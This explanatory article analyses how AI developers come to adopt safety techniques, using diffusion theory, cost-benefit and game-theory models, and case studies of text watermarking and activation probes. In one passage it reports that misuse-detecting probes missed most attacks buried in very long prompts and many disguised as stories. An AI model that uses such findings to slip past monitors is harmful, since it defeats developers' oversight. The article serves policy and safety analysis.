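# How AI developers come to adopt validated safety techniques: incentives, trust and demonstration programmes

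## What it means to adopt a safety technique, and why prevention spreads slowly

An AI safety technique is a method that lowers the chance or the size of harm from an AI system. It may be a way of training a model, a filter on its inputs and outputs, a test before release or a mathematical proof about its software. Most techniques start as a research result in one laboratory, and the result protects at most that laboratory's own users until other developers use it too. Adoption means putting a technique into regular use in products or in day-to-day development, so announcing it or trying it once does not count. The adopter is the organisation that makes this decision. Diffusion is the spread of a technique from its first adopters to others, a process that sociologists have traced among farmers and doctors.

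A technique is validated when there is evidence for it that someone other than its maker can check. Validation makes adoption easier but does not guarantee it, because a company may decline to use a well-tested safeguard for reasons unrelated to whether it works. A company may also deploy a safeguard that no outsider has examined.

### From a published result to routine use

One company published a technique for watermarking text, and a rival then chose it for its own products. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at many points several tokens would do equally well. Normally a random number determines which one the model uses. A watermarking system computes that number from a secret key and the preceding words, so anyone with the key can later test whether a text follows the resulting pattern.

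*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature*, describes SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's version of text watermarking. The system draws candidate tokens from the model's own probabilities, eight in the simplest illustration, and pairs them off in a knockout tournament. In each round, the watermarking key and the last four tokens determine a score of 0 or 1 for each candidate. The higher-scoring candidate in each pair advances, with ties broken at random, and the final winner becomes the next token. To test a passage, a detector recomputes the scores and averages them over every token and round. The average is higher for watermarked text than for other text. Detection is weaker for short passages. It is also weaker where only one next word makes sense, because the system then has no alternatives to choose between.

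Everett Rogers, author of *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), divided adoption into five steps. A person learns of an innovation, becomes persuaded, decides to adopt it, uses it and confirms the decision (Sharma and Kanekar, *Diffusion of Innovations Theory for Alcohol, Tobacco, and Drugs*, 2008). For a company, a more practical division is awareness, evaluation, trial, integration and routine use, because different people can stop the process at each stage.

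Awareness spread easily. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had proposed the basic idea in 2022, and safety researchers at rival laboratories read one another's papers. For that, they only have to agree that a result is worth their time.

At the evaluation stage, the same researchers have to convince themselves that the technique works, and product teams have to believe that it won't make the product worse. Google DeepMind had already served watermarked answers to part of its Gemini chatbot's traffic, in an experiment covering nearly 20 million responses, and found no statistically significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) cites that result and reports that internal tests found no effect on content, creativity or readability. Any developer can test the published algorithm on its own model, but nobody outside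 Google can repeat the Gemini experiment.

OpenAI already used SynthID for images and audio (*Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, 2026). For text, however, it built its own method, textGrain, which matched or beat SynthID in OpenAI's tests.

A trial exposes real customers to the technique, so product teams have to agree to it. OpenAI began with the European Union, announcing watermarks for eligible ChatGPT users there in October 2026. API customers elsewhere could turn the watermark on themselves. Anthropic chose to launch its watermark worldwide because it had no durable way to limit it by region.

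Integrating a safety technique is the job of the engineers who run the service. Large providers speed up their models with speculative sampling, in which a small model proposes several tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them. Nobody had worked out how to combine speculative sampling with a watermark, so Dathathri and colleagues designed two ways of doing it. One may slow the service but keeps the watermark easy to detect, while the other may weaken the watermark to preserve speed.

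Routine use starts when the technique is on by default, and executives make that decision. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Leadership Split Over In-House AI Watermarking Technology*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that by August 2024 OpenAI had had a working text watermark for about a year, but its leadership could not agree to release it. Internal documents put the watermark's effectiveness at 99.9% on long enough passages. Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again* quotes an insider who told the Journal that release was "just a matter of pressing a button". OpenAI publicly gave a partly technical explanation, saying that translating a text or having another model reword it could defeat the watermark.

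By then, OpenAI had publicly committed to developing watermarking tools. In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments to do so from OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google DeepMind has launched a watermarking tool for AI-generated images* (2023). OpenAI did develop a tool, but the commitment's wording did not require it to give ChatGPT users watermarked text, and its European rollout came more than three years later. A company can therefore publish a policy on a technique without adopting it, so counting signatories overstates use. Industry surveys can also overstate use, because they may include safeguards that are still being researched and do not yet protect customers. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include leading developers, lists safeguards that its members use or research.

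### Five attributes that predict speed

The share of adopters over time usually follows an S-shaped curve. It rises slowly while a few pioneers experiment, steeply once their experience persuades others, and then flattens as the remaining candidates run out. Rogers attributed differences in speed largely to how potential adopters perceive five attributes of the innovation. Health researchers have used these attributes to explain why protective habits are hard to spread. For example, *Diffusion of Innovations and HIV/AIDS* (Bertrand, 2004) applied them to HIV prevention. They also fit text watermarking well enough to score it roughly on each attribute.

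Relative advantage is how much better an innovation is than what the adopter does now. Watermarking offers the developer little advantage and may drive users away. Almost 30% of ChatGPT users told OpenAI in a 2023 survey that they would use the service less if it marked their text. The Decoder's *OpenAI has a highly accurate ChatGPT text detector* (2024) reported that a global survey commissioned by OpenAI found four-to-one support for detection. But the benefit goes mostly to teachers, editors and readers, many of whom are not paying customers. That benefit is also limited, because rewording the text can weaken detection. In OpenAI's later tests, replacing a quarter of the words in a 400-token passage with synonyms cut detection from about 92% to 17%, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (2026).

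SynthID-Text scores well on compatibility, the fit with what the adopter already has and values, because it changes only the step that picks the next token and needs no retraining. It is moderately complex. The algorithm is public and adds almost no delay, but a company must keep a key secret, run a detector and explain to the public what a positive result means. For instance, if Claude translates a person's own essay, the translation carries the mark, so a positive result shows that Claude helped produce the text but not that the ideas were Claude's.

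Trialability, the chance to experiment before committing, is excellent because a provider can watermark part of its traffic and stop the next day. Observability, or how easily others can see the results, is poor by design. Readers cannot see the mark, and OpenAI at first limited its text detector to approved researchers and expert organisations. Observability is better for images, for which OpenAI offers a public checking tool. Romero (2026), in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally*, reported that Google gave its SynthID detector for images and videos a full release in October 2026, with support for Apple's models to come "soon".

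Watermarking scores poorly on relative advantage and observability, which suggests slow adoption, and for text adoption was slow. Google was watermarking Gemini's answers by October 2024. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that it would follow, and OpenAI did the same in October. Both cited Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which since 2 August 2026 has required providers to make AI-generated text identifiable by machine. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. The law gave developers a reason to watermark text even though doing so was no more useful to paying customers than before. About 190 organisations had signed the accompanying voluntary code by the end of July.

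### Prevention and the safety tax

Watermarking's weak scores are typical of preventive innovations. Rogers (2002), in *Diffusion of preventive innovations*, defined these as innovations that usually require action now to avoid an unwanted condition later, and argued that they spread slowly in part because the reward is delayed. The reward is also hard to see, because success means that something does not happen. A developer that blocks a request for help with a cyberattack cannot know whether the user would have attempted the attack or whether it would have worked. Even a year without incidents does not show whether the safeguard was needed. Demonstration projects, which run a technique at or near full scale in realistic conditions, are one way to supply evidence that ordinary use does not provide.

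This benefit is uncertain, but the developer feels the safety tax immediately. The tax is everything a developer gives up to use a safety technique: money, computing power, speed, usefulness or time to release. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, stress that the main loss is often in performance, and that a higher tax gives developers a stronger incentive to skip the technique. Their extreme example is a rule to build nothing more capable than the AI of 2010, which would prevent catastrophe but which hardly anyone would follow. Competition adds to the pressure, since a rival that skips the technique may gain customers or time.

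A safety technique can impose a tax other than computing power. Watermarking takes very little, but OpenAI worried that it would drive users away. Google's experiment on Gemini does not settle whether it would, because thumbs-up ratings show whether users liked an answer, not whether they would keep using the product once teachers could check their homework for a watermark.

Developers have more readily adopted safety techniques that cost little or bring benefits that cover their cost. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, trains a model to give answers that human raters prefer. This makes the model less harmful, but it also turns an erratic text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. Dung and Mai note that developers now use the technique by default and that its cost is moderate. Because it has this second benefit, its popularity is poor evidence that developers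 will pay for safety alone.

Activation probes are a more telling case because their only purpose is to catch misuse. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal signals while the model processes a request. Researchers at Anthropic were among those who published work on cheap probes in 2025, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) described how Google DeepMind prepared them for its own products. The alternative, a second language model that reads every request, can double the cost of the service. A probe that passed only its uncertain cases to a language model made slightly fewer weighted errors than the language model alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide. The relative advantage was clear, at least for a company that had already decided to monitor requests.

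Evaluation still found a fault that would have made the technique useless in practice. A standard type of probe, trained on short prompts, missed 88% of attacks buried in extremely long ones. The team's redesigned probe missed 3%, though it also missed 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as stories. A separate product group at Google worked with the researchers to put probes into the live service. When the researchers set the alarm threshold, they gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack, reasoning that real attacks are very rare. This weighting is a small example of a safety tax, since it gives up some protection so that honest users meet fewer refusals.

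### Voluntary uptake

Except in the few areas where a law sets a deadline, developers mostly decide for themselves whether to adopt a safety technique. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, found that most risk-management initiatives remained voluntary. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which set out how they will respond as their models become more capable. There are few outside checks on whether companies follow these frameworks, and a study of earlier voluntary commitments found that companies had kept them unevenly.

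Uptake also differs between techniques. Nearly all leading models undergo adversarial training, in which developers attack a model and train it to resist, but formal verification, which relies on mathematical proof, is rarely used in production. Bengio and colleagues attribute part of the uncertainty about results to a lack of systematic incident reporting and monitoring, without which nobody can tell how much current practices reduce harm or how consistently companies apply them. The new legal requirements were too recent to judge, and evidence was lacking on how to encourage or enforce the adoption of safeguards across different kinds of organisation.

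## How a firm weighs an unfamiliar technique

Even a developer with no rivals could reasonably turn down a safety technique that works. Its managers would weigh the safety tax against what the technique saves the company. Adopting the technique pays if

(fall in the chance of harm) × (loss the company itself would bear) > cost.

Suppose a filter would lower the chance of a serious accident from 3% to 1%. The accident would do $2 billion of damage, of which the company would pay $300 million. The filter is worth 0.02 × $300 million, or $6 million, to the company, and 0.02 × $2 billion, or $40 million, to society as a whole. If the filter costs $10 million, a company that counts only its own costs and benefits will decline it.

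The other $1.7 billion of damage falls on outsiders, so the company leaves it out of its calculation. Liability law can make the company count some of it. In this example, the company would adopt the filter once it expected to pay for more than $500 million of the damage. But liability cannot make it count all the damage from the largest harms, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. In the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, the AI researcher David Krueger calls safety a common good and argues that developers lack a proper incentive to invest enough in it when the harm is human extinction. Executives may care about outsiders anyway, in which case they will pay for more safety than this calculation implies.

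### Doubt and the value of waiting

A company that has never used a technique has to guess how much it would help. Suppose, again with invented figures, that integrating a technique costs $10 million, which the company cannot get back. There is a 0.4 probability that the technique works on the company's systems and saves it $30 million, for instance by taking three percentage points off the chance of a $1 billion loss. Otherwise it saves nothing. In millions of dollars, adopting now is worth

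0.4 × 30 − 10 = 2.

A company that had to decide today would therefore adopt. But it can also wait until another firm has tried the technique and made the result public. Waiting leaves the company unprotected for a while, which cuts the saving to $25 million. In return, the company spends the $10 million only if the news is good, so waiting is worth

0.4 × (25 − 10) = 6.

Every other firm with the same figures also prefers to wait, so nobody produces the result they are all waiting for. Each firm gains nothing, when it could have expected $2 million from going first. Rivalry between developers can make this problem worse, but the problem can occur without it.

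A funder can get the company to adopt now by paying half of the integration cost. Adopting now is then worth 0.4 × 30 − 5, or $7 million, which is more than waiting is worth. Any contribution above $4 million would be enough. But if the company expects the same subsidy to be on offer after the result is out, waiting is worth 0.4 × (25 − 5), or $8 million, and it will still wait, so the offer has to be limited to early adopters. The funder also has to make sure that the result becomes public, since other firms learn nothing from a success that stays private.

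The probability of success matters as much as the money. With these figures and no subsidy, adopting now is better than doing nothing if the probability is above one-third, but better than waiting only if it is above two-thirds. A firm whose estimate falls between the two will therefore wait, even though it believes the technique is worth having.

### What a trial result changes

A trustworthy trial can move the estimate past that upper threshold. Of 100 techniques like the one in the example, 40 would work for the company and 60 would not. If an independent tester tried them all on systems much like the company's, it might pass 90% of those that would work (36) and wrongly pass 20% of the others (12). Of the 48 that pass, 36 would work, so a pass raises the probability that a technique would work from 0.4 to 0.75, and the company should adopt it without waiting.

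Passing a trial in a different setting is weaker evidence, because a technique may work for another laboratory's model or customers but not for this company's. For example, the probes that Google trained on short prompts failed on very long ones. Suppose that such a trial passes 70% of the techniques that would work here and 40% of those that would not. Then 28 of the 52 techniques that pass are useful, and the probability that a technique would work here rises only from 0.40 to 0.54. The company thinks better of the technique but continues to wait. Distrust of the tester has a similar effect. If a technique's maker ran the trial and could choose which results to publish, a useless technique would be more likely to appear to pass.

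| Situation | Probability that it works | Adopt now ($ million) | Wait ($ million) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trial | 0.40 | 2 | 6 | Wait |
| No trial, funder pays half for early adopters only | 0.40 | 7 | 6 | Adopt |
| Pass in a different setting | 0.54 | 6.2 | 8.1 | Wait |
| Pass in a similar setting | 0.75 | 12.5 | 11.3 | Adopt |

Real decision-makers follow this logic only in part. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. Mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, changed their beliefs when they heard them and valued studies with larger samples more highly. They did not distinguish between studies from rich and poor countries, although one might expect the setting to matter. In a separate experiment, the researchers told mayors about evidence that reminder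 letters to taxpayers work. This cheap intervention raised the probability that a municipality used such letters by 10 percentage points.

Good evidence from an organisation's own trial may still not lead to adoption. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed 30 US cities that had run 73 randomised trials of changes to their communications with residents. Although the evidence came from their own residents, the cities adopted the new version in only 27% of cases. According to the paper's results, as reported in Collins's *The illusion of evidence-based nudges*, cities adopted 25% of the versions that appeared to do harm, 25% of those with a positive but statistically insignificant effect and 30% of those with a significant positive effect. Adoption rose from 17% for the smallest third of effects to 38% for the largest third, but with so few trials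 that difference could be due to chance.

The best predictor of adoption was whether the city had tested a change to a letter or message it already sent. Such changes fit into existing routines, while a new communication needed someone to start and maintain it. DellaVigna and colleagues see organisational inertia as a leading explanation. Their result is compatible with the Brazilian one, because the mayors' experiment compared hearing about evidence with not hearing about it, whereas all of the American cities already had some. The American result suggests that AI developers will adopt a safeguard more readily if it modifies an existing step, such as a filter already in the service, than if it needs a new process, even if the evidence for the two is equally good.

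### When the workers bear the cost

Within a firm, the people who pay for a technique are often not the people who gain from it. Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017), in *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, measured how this can affect adoption in Sialkot, a Pakistani city whose factories make about 30 million footballs a year.

A standard football has 20 hexagonal and 12 pentagonal panels, which workers cut from sheets of artificial leather with a metal die. Unlike hexagons, pentagons leave gaps when laid side by side, so cutting them wasted 20–24% of each sheet. The researchers designed a die that arranged the pentagons more tightly and raised the yield from about 250 pentagons per sheet to about 275. The saving was only about 1% of total costs, but profit margins in the industry were about 8%. The typical firm would recover the full cost of switching in 43 days, or in 22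 days if it received the die free.

In May 2012 the researchers gave the die, with a blueprint and a 30-minute demonstration, to 35 firms picked at random. Another 18 received $300 in cash, equal to the value of the die, and 79 received nothing. The researchers expected rapid adoption and planned to study how the die spread to other firms. Fifteen months later, only five of the 35 had made more than 1,000 balls with it. One firm in the group that received nothing had also adopted it.

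Doubt about the technique does not easily explain this. Each firm had seen its own cutter get at least 272 pentagons from a sheet, and for most firms the money at risk was small. When the researchers asked 18 of the non-adopters for their main reason, ten said their cutters were unwilling to use the die and four cited problems with printing. The possible answers had included waiting for other firms to prove the die's value or fix its problems.

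The cutters had good reason to be unwilling. More than 90% of firms paid them by the piece, and the new die slowed them down, at least while they were learning. Unless the owner raised the rate, the firm would keep the savings while the cutter earned less per hour. Owners could easily have afforded to share the gain, because cutters' wages were less than 1% of the cost of a ball. Even if cutting pentagons took twice as long, paying for the extra time would add only about 0.15% to costs. The large firm that adopted the die without being given one, and went on to buy 40, paid its cutters a monthly salary with a performance bonus.

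Some cutters also misled their employers. One privately told the research team he could get 10 to 12 extra pieces from a sheet, then told the owner only two to four. The owner asked him to cut a sheet on the spot. He produced 275 pentagons in under two and a half minutes, and the firm later adopted the die.

Atkin and colleagues use a model to explain why an owner would take advice about a new tool from a cutter with an obvious interest in the decision. In the model, the tool may be one of three types: slower with no savings, faster at the same cost, or slower but cheaper overall. Owner and cutter agree about the first two, so the cutter's advice is useful often enough for the owner to follow it. They disagree only about the third type, which the cutter advises against and the owner then turns down. Promising the cutter higher pay if the tool saved money would solve the problem, but owners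 may not think of it, or may judge that changing the pay system is more trouble than an occasional improvement is worth.

To test this explanation, the researchers ran a second experiment in September 2013 with the 31 firms from the original group that were still in business. All 31 received a reminder and the offer of another demonstration. In 15 of them, again picked at random, the researchers also explained the conflict over pay to the owner. They offered one cutter $150 and one printer $120, about a month's earnings, for showing the owner that they could use the die well. Each group had 13 firms that had not yet adopted the die. Within six months, five of the 13 with the bonus offer had adopted it, and none of the other 13 had.

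The difference held up in statistical tests designed for samples this small. The bonus was too small a subsidy to explain the change by itself, since the typical firm stood to save about $413 a month. The effect of the payment is harder to separate from that of the explanation to the owner, because the same firms received both. One cutter refused the money, saying it was not worth the trouble he expected later.

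In an AI company, a product team judged on response speed, user growth or launch dates might be in the cutter's position. A filter that slows every answer protects the company but makes the team's figures worse. The team also knows most about how the filter affects the product, so executives will naturally ask its opinion. Executives could relax the team's speed target to allow for the filter, or count a successful integration as one of its goals. They could also ask to see the filter running instead of relying on a report. None of this has been tested in AI companies, where the problem may be worse because an executive cannot count the attacks a filter deterred the way an owner can count pentagons.

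### Short paybacks and separate budgets

Budget rules can stop a firm from adopting a technique even when no employee objects to it. Since 1976 the US Department of Energy has offered free energy audits to small and medium-sized manufacturers. University teams of engineering students and staff visit a plant, recommend ways to save energy and estimate the cost and annual saving of each. Several months later they telephone the plant to ask which recommendations it has carried out. *Information programs for technology adoption* (Anderson and Newell, 2004) analysed 38,920 recommendations made to 9,034 plants between 1981 and 2000.

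The average recommendation cost $7,400 to implement and was expected to save about $5,600 a year, so it would pay for itself in little more than a year. Plants adopted 53% of the recommendations. The study had no comparison group of plants without an audit, so it cannot show how many of these changes the plants would have made anyway. But most plants received several recommendations, so the researchers could compare decisions within the same plant and so exclude general differences between eager and reluctant managers.

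Each plant's payback cut-off was estimated from the longest payback it had accepted and the shortest it had refused. Half of the plants had a cut-off of 1.2 years or less, and 79% were below two years. For equipment that lasts ten years, a 1.2-year cut-off means requiring a return of about 80% a year. A safety technique that cost $10 million and reduced a developer's expected losses by $4 million a year for ten years would return four times its cost, but it would take two and a half years to pay back, which is longer than most of these plants would accept.

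Plants also gave more weight to the initial cost than to later savings. A 10% higher cost lowered the chance of adoption by about 0.8 percentage points, while a 10% larger annual saving raised it by about 0.6. This favours paying part of a firm's integration cost upfront over promising it the same sum later. But costs and savings left much of the variation in adoption unexplained. Plants turned down about 30% of the recommendations that would have paid for themselves almost at once and accepted about 30% of those with payback periods close to nine years.

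The plants' own explanations reveal only a little about why they rejected recommendations. The auditors recorded these explanations from 1991, and the most common, at 27%, was that the plant was still considering the matter. About 7% of the rejected projects were too expensive initially, a similar share failed for lack of staff to analyse or carry them out, and bureaucratic restrictions accounted for only 2% of the answers. Many of the other answers were so vague that Anderson and Newell could not tell whether a project was a poor investment or had met an obstacle inside the firm.

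In earlier surveys of such firms, most regarded $5,000 as a large investment whatever the benefit. Projects of $10,000 or more often had to be approved in the capital budget, while managers could pay for smaller ones from production or maintenance funds. An AI company's safety researchers may face a similar limit. They can perhaps run a small classifier on their own allocation of computing power, but for a technique that needs more servers or changes to shared infrastructure, they have to persuade a finance or engineering division with other priorities.

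Managers had some reason to doubt the auditors' estimates. Studies of other energy programmes found that actual savings were typically 50–80% of those predicted. A manager who expects such exaggeration may demand a very short payback period to compensate, which also rules out projects whose savings were not exaggerated. Better audits may help. In a later US programme, customers adopted more than 65% of measures after investment-grade audits, which are detailed enough to support a spending decision (Perkins and Maxwell, *Energy audit impacts delivering sustained savings*). The programmes differed in other ways, so the higher rate may not be due to the audits alone.

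### Judging work from outside

A company needs some expertise of its own to interpret a trial result correctly. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) used the term for a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, assimilate it and put it to commercial use. They argued that this ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows about related subjects. They illustrated this with an experiment on individual learning, in which students who knew the programming language Pascal learned another, LISP, much more effectively than beginners did.

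Firms that do their own research are therefore better at using other people's. In-house skill makes it easier to tell whether a technique would work, and may make the technique easier to integrate. Google's researchers were able to redesign their failed probes, but a company without such staff might have put the faulty version into service or rejected probes altogether. So not every developer can use a safety technique, even when it is published free of charge.

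A firm probably needs more than one expert to assess an unfamiliar technique. Cohen and Levinthal describe "gatekeepers", employees who follow outside research and translate it for their colleagues, but those colleagues also need enough background to understand them. When a field is changing quickly and nobody knows where in the firm a new idea will be useful, Cohen and Levinthal recommend exposing a fairly broad range of staff to outside work. If an AI company leaves this job to its safety team, the engineers who would have to integrate a technique may be unable to judge it. This knowledge also builds up over time, so a firm that neglects a subject early on may struggle to catch up.

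Expertise can also isolate a group, because colleagues who share a specialised language communicate well with each other but may lose touch with ideas that other people express differently. At the extreme, they develop the "not invented here" habit of discounting work because it comes from outside. Cohen and Levinthal suggest, without testing it, that this may explain why project groups in a 1982 study by Katz and Allen communicated less with outsiders the longer their members had worked together.

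A company can sensibly give outside work somewhat less weight, since the setting may differ and the technique's maker may exaggerate. This caution becomes prejudice when good evidence no longer changes anyone's mind. A company that ignored every outside trial would stay at the original probability of 0.4 and keep waiting, however many trials the technique passed. Caution and prejudice can be hard to tell apart from outside. For example, OpenAI's tests gave it a reason to prefer its own text watermark, though its decision to build one looks like a case of "not invented here".

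### Spending a limited safety budget

A developer usually has several techniques to choose from and will not adopt all of them. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, an essay from an AI safety research organisation, describes a developer that will sacrifice only so much usefulness for safety. Such a developer chooses the techniques that reduce risk most for each unit of usefulness lost, until it reaches that limit.

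For example, a company might be willing to spend $10 million to reduce the chance of a serious accident. Retraining its model would cost $6 million and lower that chance by 3 percentage points. Monitoring would cost $4 million and lower it by 1.6 points, while an extra round of testing would also cost $4 million but lower it by only 1 point. The company would pay for retraining and monitoring. It might pay for testing if researchers made it cheaper or more effective, or if the company became willing to spend $14 million.

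This account fits a developer that shares the safety researchers' concerns but is in a hurry, perhaps because a less careful competitor is close behind. It can also fit a developer that cares less about the risk but makes concessions to keep valuable employees. If those employees understand the techniques, they will ask for the ones that do the most good within the expense and delay the company will accept.

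The account fails when the developer is trying to satisfy people who judge safety differently. Staff may demand a measure without having thought much about it. Outside assessors have to focus on points they can justify to their audience, and regulators have to choose in advance measures they will be able to verify. In the example, an assessor might be able to confirm that the extra testing took place but not be able to check the monitoring. The company could then get more credit for testing and choose it over monitoring, even though it costs the same and provides less protection.

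A legal limit on the total risk a developer may impose would in principle restore the efficient choice, because the company would look for the cheapest way to meet it. Redwood Research thinks such a limit is unlikely to work because it expects official risk assessments to be inaccurate. It advises people who want developers to adopt a technique to consider how easily outsiders can understand and verify it, as well as what it costs. It also favours techniques that remain useful when the company applying them is not very committed to making them work.

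## How competition between developers changes the choice

In the examples so far, a company's best choice depended only on its own costs and savings. A developer with a rival also has to consider what will happen to its sales if it adopts a safety technique and the rival does not.

Suppose two developers sell similar products. Each decides once whether to adopt a technique, without knowing what the other will do. Adopting it reduces a developer's expected losses by $5 million and costs $3 million. A developer that adopts alone also loses sales worth $4 million to its rival, perhaps because its product refuses more requests. These figures are again invented. The table gives one developer's payoffs in millions of dollars, and its rival faces the same choice.

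| | Rival adopts | Rival does not adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Developer adopts | 5 − 3 = 2 | 5 − 3 − 4 = −2 |
| Developer does not adopt | 4 | 0 |

Whatever its rival does, a developer gets 2 more by not adopting. So neither adopts and each gets 0, although each would have got 2 if both had adopted. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Trusting the rival does not solve it, because a developer that is certain its rival will adopt still gets 4 by declining and only 2 by adopting.

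Now suppose researchers make the technique cheaper and less noticeable to customers, so that the cost and the lost sales fall to 0.5 each. If both developers adopt it, each gets 4.5. If only one adopts it, that developer gets 4 and its rival gets 0.5. Adopting leaves each developer better off by 4 whatever its rival does, so both adopt.

With these payoffs, a developer adopts if

saving > cost + sales lost by adopting alone.

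In the first version, the company does not adopt the technique, because 5 is less than 3 + 4. A funder who paid half of the cost would not change the decision, because 5 is still less than 1.5 + 4, although the same share was enough in the earlier example of a company without rivals. To change it, the funder would have to pay more than 2 of the 3, or a regulator would have to fine non-adopters more than 2.

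The result depends on customers moving to the unprotected product. If they preferred the protected one, a developer that adopted the technique alone would gain sales, and competition would push both developers towards adopting it.

This result also depends on the rival picking up every sale that the adopter loses. Suppose the lone adopter still loses 4 but the rival gains only 1, because most of the departing customers stop using such products. Each developer then does best to copy the other. If the rival adopts, a developer gets 2 by adopting and 1 by holding back. If the rival holds back, it gets −2 by adopting and 0 by holding back. A credible assurance that the rival will adopt is then enough to make a developer adopt, without a fine or a subsidy.

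Finally, the developers choose only once. If they faced the same choice every year, each could adopt the technique for as long as the other did. Dropping it would earn a developer 4 in the first year and nothing afterwards, while keeping it would earn 2 every year. Keeping it is more profitable if the developer values a dollar of next year's profit at more than 50 cents today. But this works only if each developer can see whether the other is still using the technique, which is difficult with a safeguard that runs inside a company's own systems.

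### Watermarking before and after the law

Text watermarking resembles the first version of the game, except that nearly all of the cost is lost sales and the developer saves little by adopting it. OpenAI held back a watermark that already worked after its survey of ChatGPT users gave it reason to fear losing sales.

Google faced the same rivals but, unlike OpenAI, chose to watermark its model's text, and it did so for Gemini well before the EU required it. This may be because Google, after a reassuring live test, expected to lose fewer customers than OpenAI expected to.

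Anthropic and OpenAI followed in marking AI-generated output once Article 50 of the EU's AI Act applied to them and their competitors. Now that the extra time for existing systems has run out, a European who leaves ChatGPT to avoid the mark should find one in any other chatbot that complies, so a developer loses few sales by adopting it. The law also exposes companies to penalties, and the timing alone doesn't show how much they were influenced by that threat and how much by knowing that their competitors faced the same rule.

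OpenAI's decision to begin with users in the EU fits the game's prediction for a company that still expects to lose customers elsewhere. Anthropic applied the technique more widely than the law required because the mark was difficult to limit by region.

### Races to be first

In the two-developer game, the unprotected product wins a few sales, but in a race the faster developer may win the whole market or a lead that others cannot close. Economists studied patent races long before AI and found that competition can speed up innovation and lead firms to move early. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) traces how later researchers added safety to these models.

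*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), an early and influential paper, models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, each of which can go faster by skimping on precautions. The danger can rise with the number of teams, the enmity between them, and how much they know about each other's progress. The last finding suggests that openness about capabilities may not have the same effect as openness about safeguards.

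Han and colleagues (2020) modelled an idealised race in which developers choose between safe and unsafe work and copy strategies that bring high payoffs. Later versions of the model added regulation, incentives, voluntary commitments and differences between developers. Other researchers have modelled races between countries, where uncertainty about a rival can lead to risky deployment. These results are deduced from assumed payoffs, and there is little direct evidence of how people behave in such races.

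Fernández Domingos and Han reported an experiment in July 2026 in which each participant played a company racing one competitor. They recruited 471 people online and analysed 338 of them, in 172 pairs. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half. Each player earned 1 unit if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

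Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, or half that for a tie. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. With a 60% maximum, a winner who chose Unsafe in half of the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

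The researchers had registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. Participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and their appetite for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, did not predict their behaviour. In the 10% group, which the researchers added later, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time, a small to moderate difference from the other groups of about a third of a standard deviation.

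The clearest pattern was that participants imitated their competitors. If the competitor had chosen Unsafe in the previous round, the odds that a participant would choose Unsafe were roughly 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the statistical model. Participants who began with Unsafe were also somewhat more likely to choose it later.

The evidence on falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. In one model, when both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead cut their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter (p = 0.048). The estimate was smaller and not statistically significant in a similar model (p = 0.113), and slightly in the opposite direction in a simpler one. Fernández Domingos and Han searched for these patterns only after the registered predictions had failed, so both patterns still need to be confirmed in a new experiment.

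Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much less often people would choose Unsafe without one. Participants' choices put no one else at risk, whereas real developers impose much of the danger on outsiders. Developers also answer to regulators, investors and staff over years, while participants played nine or ten rounds for a few pounds. Still, if companies imitate each other as participants did, one company's visible decision to drop or keep a safeguard could spread to others.

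### Rivals who gain from being safer

Competition has the opposite effect when a company loses customers by being unsafe. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider of a language model and several competing firms that build products on it. In its example, the firms are travel agencies with AI chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, so it has a reason to pay for more safety training.

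In the model, the provider first decides how much safety training to do. It then bargains with each firm over the fee for access, and the firms add safety training of their own before competing for customers. A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

a + b/n^β,

where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, n is the amount of safety training, b is how much accidents cost when training is scarce, and β is how quickly training reduces them. Each firm keeps adding training until a little more would cost as much as it saves.

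A firm with lower costs also takes customers from its competitors. This benefits the firm but not the industry as a whole, so firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. By Tsoy's formulas, if five firms sell moderately similar products (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1) and β is 1, each firm's product gets about 50% more safety training than would be best for total profit. That is still slightly less than would be best for the firms and their customers together, even without counting the harm accidents do to customers.

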